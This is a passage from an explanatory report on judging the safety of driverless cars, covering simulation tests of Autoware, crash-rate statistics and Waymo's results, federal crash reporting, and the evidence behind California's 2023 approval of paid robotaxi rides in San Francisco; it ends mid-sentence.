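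*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS that many researchers use. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
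| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

In simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so it didn't have to detect anyone with its own sensors. A car could do well in this version of the test and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

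The simulated traffic also revealed a fault that a fixed list of cases could easily miss. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another car edged in at one particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. The competency test assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. This fault shows that the assumption can be wrong for software, though it is fair for a person who has learned to use roundabouts.

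The team also tried the competency test on a real Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, which needs a human to supervise it. The car drove at about 20 mph on a closed track and passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a child dummy crossing the road. Ten cases are too few to establish much, because even if they were a random sample, a car that failed one case in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Liu and colleagues presented the track runs only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help.

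## What did crash statistics prove, and after how many miles?

Ten track runs were too few to say much about a Tesla, and road tests can also be too short. Crashes are rare, so a car can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. The rarer the event, the more miles it takes to compare the car with human drivers. A few million miles can be enough for injuries, but deaths require hundreds of millions.

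### The rule of three

Suppose a car crashes at a steady average rate of *r* per mile, and one crash doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it drives *n* miles without crashing is then e^(−*rn*), which is below 5% if *r* is higher than about 3/*n*. So after *n* miles without a crash, statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the crash rate, and call this the rule of three.

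A car with no crashes in a million miles has a crash rate of at most 3 per million miles, with 95% confidence. Its true rate could be far lower, but the record can't show that. One crash over the same distance raises the upper limit to about 4.7 per million miles, and two crashes raise it to 6.3.

### California's mileage minimums

Before a company can deploy an ordinary driverless car in California, it must test for at least 50,000 miles with a driver in the seat and another 50,000 without one. A clean record over 50,000 miles shows only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers in four of Waymo's cities have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A clean record over 50,000 miles therefore can't rule out a crash rate 14 times as high as theirs.

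Luck strongly affects crash counts over a distance as short as 50,000 miles. A car with ten times the human crash rate would have a 13% chance of finishing that distance without a crash, while a car as safe as a human driver would have an 18% chance of crashing at least once.

Only the second 50,000 miles test the car on its own, because a clean record in the first stage partly reflects the skill of the test drivers, who are there to prevent crashes. Covington, a law firm, combines the two stages for a total of 100,000 miles. Using that total would halve the bound to 30, but it would also credit the car with the test drivers' skill.

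The California DMV sets other minimums for slow vehicles, trucks over 10,000 pounds, and companies that want to amend a permit, for example to add a new area. The last column applies the rule of three to each minimum.

| Vehicle and step | Minimum test miles | Upper bound after a clean record, events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, each testing stage | 50,000 | 60 |
| Ordinary car, permit amendment | 25,000 | 120 |
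| Low-speed vehicle, each testing stage or amendment | 10,000 | 300 |
| Heavy truck, each testing stage | 500,000 | 6 |
| Heavy truck, permit amendment | 250,000 | 12 |

A truck company may drive up to 400,000 miles of each testing stage in other states if it files the reports that California would have required. It may drive up to 200,000 miles out of state for an amendment. The truck minimums come much closer to a useful bound on crashes, but trucks can do more damage when they crash.

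The minimums can still catch a very bad system. Autoware, the open-source software that crashed about once every 330 miles in simulated traffic, would at that rate have about 150 crashes in 50,000 miles. The test miles also produce enough hard braking and system failures for the DMV to estimate how often they happen. The company has to drive those miles throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). But no company can show in 50,000 miles that its car is as safe as a human driver, so the DMV has to find that evidence elsewhere in the application.

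### Why deaths take so many more miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. It used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

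That is also the most favorable case, since one death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said it might therefore be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them were on the road. This proved true for Waymo. Regulators had almost no statistical evidence about deaths when they let it open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it did not reach 271 million driverless miles until June 2026.

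It takes far fewer miles to test a driverless car's injury rate than its death rate, because injuries are more common. RAND put the US rates for 2015 at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, so injuries were about 70 times as common. By the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the US rate.

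### The federal crash reports

Most of the public data on automated-vehicle crashes comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It requires the companies it names, 106 of them by May 2026, to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Makers of driver-assistance systems that need a human's full attention must report only the more serious crashes.

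Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report an ADS crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, if any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

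The 2025 amendment, which took effect on June 16, lets companies leave many small collisions unreported. Before then, they had to report any property damage, even from a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Now they can leave out damage of $1,000 or less, unless the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, if another driver gently bumps a stationary driverless car, its operator no longer has to file a report. A drop in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't show that the cars improved.

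The reports also can't show how often a company's cars crash, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted the counts for exposure, such as miles driven. Some crashes appear more than once, and companies must report allegations they haven't verified.

When the order came up for renewal in 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to collect more information, but the agency refused to add fleet mileage or near misses. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it is not currently designed to support comparison scorecards. That is reasonable for an agency whose main power is to order recalls, since one report of a car hitting a cyclist may be enough to start an investigation. But the public can't calculate a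 crash rate from the crash reports without the mileage.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. OMB, the White House budget office, also lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess automated driving, which would identify "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes".

### How to build a human benchmark

Even over many miles, a crash rate means little without a human benchmark. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. The comparison takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them could change the result.

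Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars have to use the same unit. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

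The human and robotaxi figures also have to cover similar roads. Waymo uses police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and excludes freeways from both the human data and its own. It then weights the human figures by where in each city its own cars drive. If people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. The weighting can't adjust for people crashing more often late at night, because public mileage records don't show the time of day.

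The next step corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Dividing the police count by 0.68 to account for this raises the human rate by 47%. The estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Finally, someone has to choose which crashes to count. Minor collisions are the most common, but the two records cover them very differently. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and few people would call the police about a bump like that. Injury crashes matter more, but whether a crash counts as one depends partly on whether someone complains of pain. Airbag deployments are less open to dispute because sensors trigger them when an impact is hard enough.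 Waymo makes no correction for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on both measures.

More serious crashes are rarer, so it takes more miles to compare their rates. Waymo's benchmarks are 3.77 injury crashes, 1.61 airbag crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, to show that its cars did no worse than these benchmarks, a company would need about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, 1.9 million without an airbag crash and 14 million without a serious-injury crash.

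### Waymo's results

Waymo's researchers published a comparison at 7.1 million miles in 2024, and the company has updated the results as its fleet has grown. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives the figures at about 22 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives figures from a peer-reviewed study at 56.7 million. The next two rows come from company posts, Waymo at 170 million and Waymo (2026) at 220 million. The last row comes from Waymo's safety data page. The intervals are approximate because the latest human benchmark is used for every row.

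| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes | 95% interval for serious-injury or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | – | – |
| 56.7 million | – | – | 85% | 40% to 98% |
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% | 76% to 98% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% | 85% to 99% |

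After 56.7 million miles, the driverless cars had been in about two serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about twelve. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly have been as small as 40%. By June 2026 the lowest plausible reduction was 85%, although the headline estimate had risen by only ten points.

The next table shows the June 2026 results in more detail. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

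| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals account only for chance, not for error in the benchmark, which is now the larger uncertainty for injury crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the size of Waymo's advantage in each city depends mainly on the benchmark.

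San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If the city's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be very large, at about 76%.

Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 compared with an expected 404. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, 48% fewer than expected, and they make up almost half of all its injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and in many of the rear-end crashes the other driver probably hit the Waymo.

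### An independent count

Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies. Other researchers reviewed the papers before publication, and anyone can download the data. But reviewers usually check a study's methods without redoing the calculations, so an analysis by outsiders is stronger evidence.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines*, in which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They decided that only 22% of 736 crashes would have been reported. They always included a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

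That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

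The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Waymo. It compares crashes that Waymo *should* have reported to the police with those that people actually reported, and around half of all human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they may have excluded some that a stricter reader would have kept.

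The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo's own analysis finds one of its largest advantages in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so their results can differ. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. If police there record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, the city's human drivers would look safer than they are.

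IIHS relied on Waymo for the miles and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes, so Waymo could distort the results of both studies. But to create the whole injury advantage, it would have to claim more than five times the miles it drove or conceal about 840 crashes in which somebody was hurt. Other drivers, hospitals or the police would know about many of those crashes. NHTSA compares the companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, so it would probably notice if that many were missing.

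### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains only about three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. At Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths.

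If none of those three crashes had killed anyone, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.7. The record therefore shows a large reduction in serious injuries, but it can't show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the crash "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report before publishing. The national death rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers only city streets.

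There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and the company's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler also suggest that deaths would fall. A large fall in serious injuries would normally come with a fall in deaths. But this evidence is indirect, and the inference could be wrong if automated cars had a rare fault that killed people without causing many lesser injuries.

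### Is the average driver too easy to beat?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's headline on the IIHS study called human driving a "way too low" safety bar. A city that could cut its crashes with lower speed limits or stricter enforcement might reasonably hold robotaxis to a higher standard than the safety record of its current drivers.

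Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It would also like a benchmark for sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober and drunk people drive in each city. An insurance-claims study that Waymo cites narrowed the comparison to drivers of recent car models, and the gap between Waymo and human drivers hardly shrank.

By a rough calculation, if careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate is still 64% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need a rate less than a fifth of the average, or just over a quarter without the correction for unreported crashes. Neither rate seems likely for ordinary sober drivers on the same streets, though a small group of exceptionally good drivers might achieve it.

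Empty cars could also bias the injury comparison, because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a rider who could be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars can explain only part of the injury result.

### New software and shared faults

A person who has driven safely for 20 years is likely to drive much the same way next week, but Waymo's next software version could be worse than earlier ones. Its record combines many versions and several kinds of vehicle. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so quickly. About 50 million of the 271 million miles date from April to June 2026. It also says that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to analyze.

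Crash statistics are slow to show whether a new software release is more dangerous. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week and has 2 or 3 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 5 the next week, but a week that bad would happen by chance about one time in eight. The increase would probably become clear after about five weeks, by which time the new software would have caused a dozen or so extra injury crashes. Waymo therefore has to judge a release by other means before deploying it, as it acknowledges on its data page.

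The calculation also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. That is reasonable for human drivers, who rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. But cars running the same software can fail together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power outage. A fault that appears only in an unusual event wouldn't affect the crash rate until that event happened.

Waymo's results come from five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. The company has since opened in Denver, where snow is common, and the results provide little evidence of how its cars will do there in winter. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern about the data, since the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the vehicles they studied.

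### Harm without a collision

These crash rates don't include cases where a driverless car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything, though the delay may cause a death. The US Department of Transportation has told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, saying a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

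Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that its cars may have helped to cause without being hit, such as a pile-up behind one that braked for no reason. The Standing General Order covers these crashes, but Waymo excludes them for consistency, because police databases leave out human drivers who contribute to crashes in the same way. The exclusion removes a kind of harm that might be more common with automated cars. The comparison does include crashes in which somebody runs into a stopped Waymo.

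Most of these problems have no human benchmark, since nobody records how often ordinary drivers block an ambulance. To assess them, a regulator has to look at the incidents directly. California's new reports on immobilized vehicles should help, but they will give a rate for driverless cars with no human rate to compare it to.

### Can any other company make the same claim?

As of July 2026, no American operator except Waymo published its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Its researchers found 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that people would normally have reported to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo when test drives with a human supervisor are included. Without the mileage, nobody outside Zoox can tell whether its count is low because its cars are safer or because they had hardly driven.

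A rival whose cars had injury crashes at half the rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities could usually show the difference after about 5 million driverless miles, far fewer than Waymo has driven. It would need roughly 90 million miles to show a difference in serious injuries, and even Waymo hasn't driven enough to show one in deaths.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the current reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues called their method unsustainable because they had to review the crash descriptions manually, and NHTSA expects more than 5,000 reports a year from automated driving systems. California's new monthly mileage reports let the DMV calculate crash rates for the companies that test there. A company that operates only in other states can keep its mileage private.

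## On what evidence were paid driverless rides approved in San Francisco?

The large crash comparisons did not exist when the CPUC voted on Waymo's application to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. On August 10, 2023, after nearly six hours of public testimony, the commissioners approved it three to one, according to KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations*. Waymo could charge fares anywhere in the city, at any hour, in rain or fog, with no limit on the number of cars. The commission explained its reasons in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), so outsiders can compare the evidence it required with the evidence it relied on.

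### What Waymo had to submit

The commission had set the requirements in a 2020 ruling known as the Deployment Decision. Waymo needed a charter-party carrier permit, a DMV deployment permit, and a statement and map of the operational design domain (ODD) that the DMV had approved. It also had to explain how it would tell passengers that the car had no driver and how it would get their consent.

The commission itself required very little driving experience. Waymo had to attest that at least one car representative of its fleet had operated on California roads for 30 days after the DMV issued the permit. The commission set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

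The most important document was the Passenger Safety Plan. Waymo's plan described signals on the car's roof that help riders find it and warn other road users that someone is getting in or out. It also covered complaints, emergencies and unplanned stops. Waymo could leave out the section on assaults between strangers sharing a car because it did not offer shared rides.

The commission's staff found that the plan covered every required topic and that its strategies were reasonable. But a plan is evidence of preparation, and a company whose cars stall often can still write a sensible procedure for handling stalled cars.

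The commission acknowledged that the Deployment Decision set no "specific criteria for operational performance" and did not make a permit depend on past results. In 2020, it had considered setting targets but chose to collect data first and revisit the question when the industry was more mature.

### What the commission relied on

The commission left driving safety to the DMV, as it would again in 2026, and therefore refused to narrow the areas and conditions in which Waymo was approved to drive or to cap its fleet. Neither agency set a crash rate for Waymo to meet, so neither approval meant that the company had met a measured level of safety.

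The commission also looked at the federal crash reports, which showed no injury collisions involving a driverless Waymo in California through March 15, 2023. The commission called this encouraging and wrote that Waymo had "maintained a good safety record".

It did not say how many driverless miles the record covered. If Waymo had driven 2 million of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 150 injury crashes per 100 million miles. That bound is too high to show that the cars were even as safe as human drivers.

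The resolution's 18 formal findings also omit the crash record and base the approval on a complete application and a plan that reasonably protects passengers. Three commissioners gave much the same reason when they voted. John Reynolds said the resolutions were before them "because these carriers satisfy our rules". Waymo's good crash record made the decision easier to defend, but it was not required for the permit.

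### What San Francisco wanted

San Francisco's transport agencies and the mayor's disability office had protested against the application in January 2023. They asked the commission to limit paid rides rather than ban them, by keeping the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour and letting the fleet grow in steps as performance improved. They also wanted companies to report new data on unplanned stops and other problems, and the public to have at least 30 days to review it before each expansion.

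At that point, most of the city's evidence concerned Cruise. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, the large majority by Cruise's cars. The city admitted it couldn't tell whether Waymo appeared less often because its cars were better or because they drove less.

Waymo appeared much more often that spring. San Francisco (2023), in comments filed on May 31, gave these monthly counts of incidents involving driverless cars:

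| Month, 2023 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 |
| February | 19 | 10 |
| March | 59 | 34 |
| April | 57 | 30 |

In one of the January incidents, a Waymo drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. In April, another blocked a fire engine in the Glen Park neighborhood. The reports came from residents, city staff, the press and social media, and the city believed most incidents went unreported.

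The fire department's evidence was more serious. Its staff had written 18 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work by May, and 55 by August 7, when several commissioners attended a conference on the problem. In its September application for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) summarized the testimony of Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson, who described cars that blocked fire stations, drove into emergency scenes, and hit or nearly hit hoses and firefighters. She said a fire can double in size in a minute.

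Waymo told the conference that its staff had gone out to retrieve a car 58 times, and that these cases took an average of 10 minutes to resolve. Firefighters who wanted a car moved had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car's window, but most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls.

### The city's injury estimate

The city also challenged the claim that Waymo had a good safety record, and pointed out that the commission had no method for telling a good record from a poor one. The city estimated Waymo's injury rate from public data for June to November 2022. Waymo had reported two collisions with injuries in 1,922,825 miles, or 104 per 100 million miles. The national rate was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, so the city put Waymo's rate at 1.3 times the national average.

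The commission correctly answered that two collisions in less than 2 million miles were too few for such a comparison. At the national rate, Waymo would average 1.5 such collisions over that distance and have two or more about 45% of the time. The 95% interval for its true rate is about 13 to 376 per 100 million miles, so the data are consistent with anything from one-sixth of the national rate to almost five times that rate.

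The commission's other statistical objection was that a national average includes country roads and freeways, while Waymo drove in a dense city. A local comparison would probably have favored Waymo. Waymo's later benchmark for human drivers on San Francisco's streets, which corrects for unreported crashes, is 671 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the city's own figure for Waymo is 84% lower. However, the benchmark may be too high, and the 2022 miles included trips with a test driver.

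The commission's argument about blame was less convincing. In one of the two collisions, another car hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red arrow. In the other, a driver swerved around a merging Waymo and said they had then hit a pickup truck; Waymo reported no contact with its own car. The commission faulted the city for ignoring this context. But the national average also includes people who were hit and were not at fault, so leaving such crashes out of only Waymo's count would have biased the comparison in its favor. The context also came from Waymo, which had written both accounts.

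Both cars had a test driver aboard, as did the cars in two earlier collisions that the city cited. The collisions therefore did not contradict the commission's narrower statement that no driverless Waymo in California had been in an injury collision.

### Why the commission called the incidents "anecdotes"

The commission agreed with the city that unplanned stops and bad encounters with firefighters were hazards, and it included the stops in its formal findings. But it wrote that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the outcome, and told the city to take part in a separate proceeding on data collection.

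The incident counts had a weakness, because nobody could turn them into rates. Waymo was expanding its driverless service that spring, so six times as many reports could mean worse driving, more driving or more public attention. Many of the reports also concerned Cruise, and those provide little evidence about Waymo's software.

But the city could not fix this. The commission did not require companies to report unplanned stops, and Waymo had claimed confidentiality for the quarterly reports it did file. When someone requested Waymo's crash data from the DMV in 2021, the department invited the company to seek a court order blocking the release of full crash reports, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023).

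The fire department's reports are also stronger evidence than the word "anecdotes" suggests. A firefighter's written report that a driverless car blocked their engine is good evidence that it did, even if the report can't show how often this happens.

Part of the commission's answer was procedural. Under its rules, a protest can't reargue an earlier order or rest only on policy objections, so staff downgraded the city's protest to a "response". The commission also refused to consider an environmental review at this stage, writing that "we need the data this step will generate". The city had wanted data before the expansion.

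The commission also said that cities could enforce the vehicle code. The city replied that state law gave officers no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, such as running a red light, so Waymo faced no consequence for an offense over which a person might lose their license.

### Who had the better argument in 2023?

The commission was right to reject the injury estimate, and the evidence did not justify refusing Waymo a permit. Thirty-eight organizations and politicians had also written in support, including several groups for blind and disabled people, who stood to benefit from the service and would have been worse off if it were delayed.

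The city had the better argument about permit conditions. It could show that driverless cars were getting in firefighters' way without a reliable crash rate, and it was asking for limits that the commission could lift later. The commission could at least have required reports of unplanned stops as a condition of the permit. It said new requirements belonged in the separate proceeding, but it also said it could modify any permit it issued.

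Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted no, wanted to delay the vote. She called the conclusion about the companies' safety record "short-sighted" and said the commission needed a better explanation of why the incidents happened. Her colleague Darcie Houck voted yes but asked staff to report back in three months, with options for limiting the number of cars if they found more interference with emergency crews. The city objected that such safeguards should come before an unlimited expansion.

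The commission's decision on Cruise the same day shows the weakness of a test that ignores performance. Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and it wanted to do so throughout the city at all hours. Its cars accounted for most of the reported incidents. The staff could have decided the request themselves, but they sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy concerns. The commission applied the same test, a complete file and a reasonable plan, and approved the request without new limits. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October. The test couldn't distinguish between the two companies, even though the city's evidence already suggested a difference.

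### What the appeal court decided

San Francisco challenged the Waymo decision in the California Court of Appeal. In November 2024, its lawyers argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). On January 14, 2025, three justices upheld the permit in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*.

The city could get the commission's findings overturned only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did", according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Perkins Coie. The justices thought it reasonable for the commission to focus on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about the subject. The commission had adopted that division of labor in its Deployment Decision, which nobody challenged at the time.

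The court found that the phrase "good safety record" was supported because driverless Waymos had been involved in few incidents, and those were minor. The justices rejected the city's injury rate as an "extrapolated number" from limited data that did not account for differences such as rural driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

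The city had also argued that Waymo's traffic violations broke the terms of its permit. The court considered the violations isolated, and the commission denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious violations".

The court found that the commission acted lawfully. The ruling doesn't establish that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers in 2023, because the court only had to decide whether a reasonable commissioner could be satisfied with the record. Under that standard, the commission could probably also have imposed the city's conditions and won in court.

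### Later approvals and new data rules

The commission adopted new reporting rules in November 2024, 15 months after the vote. The rules added a category of "stoppage events", which covers the kind of incident the city had been counting from 911 calls. Waymo had warned that, without an expert review of each event, nobody could be sure whether a stopped car had needed the remote assistance it received.

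The new data did not show how cars that stalled in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 had affected police and firefighters, so the commission had to ask the companies and others, according to the city's transport agency (SFMTA, 2026). Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved one of its cars themselves, but said it couldn't speak for their wider experience. It at first claimed its data on the stops were confidential.

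Meanwhile, Waymo's service kept growing through staff approvals of its updated safety plan, which need no vote by the commissioners.

| Staff approval | New territory | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and San Mateo counties; freeways | Los Angeles and others asked the commissioners to review it |
| May 19, 2025 | More of the San Francisco Peninsula, including San José | No protests; 23 responses in support |
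| August 14, 2026 | More of the Bay Area and Los Angeles; Sacramento; San Diego | San Diego's transit agency objected; 29 responses in support |

The commission needed little driving evidence for the first of these approvals. Its staff approved Waymo's updated plan six weeks after the company filed it (CPUC, 2024). The approval covered paid driverless rides on freeways, although Waymo had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver (Axios, *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways*, 2024). The commissioners later upheld the approval over the protests of local officials (TechSpot).

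Opposition had faded by the next round, the expansion to San José, for which CPUC (2025) lists no protests. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the 2026 approval then allowed Waymo to enter two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego.

In September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed changes to several rules. Los Angeles had asked for a new 30-day attestation when a company moves onto a new type of road, such as freeways. Baker rejected this because he reasoned that companies already in service have the road experience the attestation was meant to ensure. His proposal would also let companies offer free driverless rides at airports during the pilot stage, if the airport agrees and the company updates its safety plan. If the DMV lifts a company's suspension, the company would have to show the commission's staff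 that it had fixed the cause before carrying passengers again.

The commission has since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports (Hale, 2026, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*). None of Baker's proposed changes would set a performance threshold for a permit.

State lawmakers have gone further than the commission on blocked emergency crews. From 2028, local authorities can fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Cities had no such penalty in 2023, when Waymo said it took 10 minutes on average to retrieve a car. A blockage of that length would still not lead to a fine under the new law.

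## What is a safety case, and does anyone check it?

In a safety case, a company explains why its evidence shows that its cars are safe enough. It can draw on all the evidence described so far, including simulations, test miles and crash rates. When the CPUC let Waymo charge for driverless rides in 2023, it left driving safety to the DMV, which did not yet ask for a safety case. Since April 2026, the DMV's rules have required companies to describe one for every kind of permit.

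### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. The argument breaks this claim into smaller, testable ones and gives reasons why together they establish the main claim. Evidence, such as a test report, supports each smaller claim. The argument also depends on assumptions that it doesn't prove, such as how fast people walk.

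Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, distinguish this argument from the safety case, which also includes the documents the argument cites. A reader who has only the argument can check its logic but not whether the test reports support it.

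Suppose a driverless taxi is passing a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 8 meters ahead. The distance the car needs to stop is

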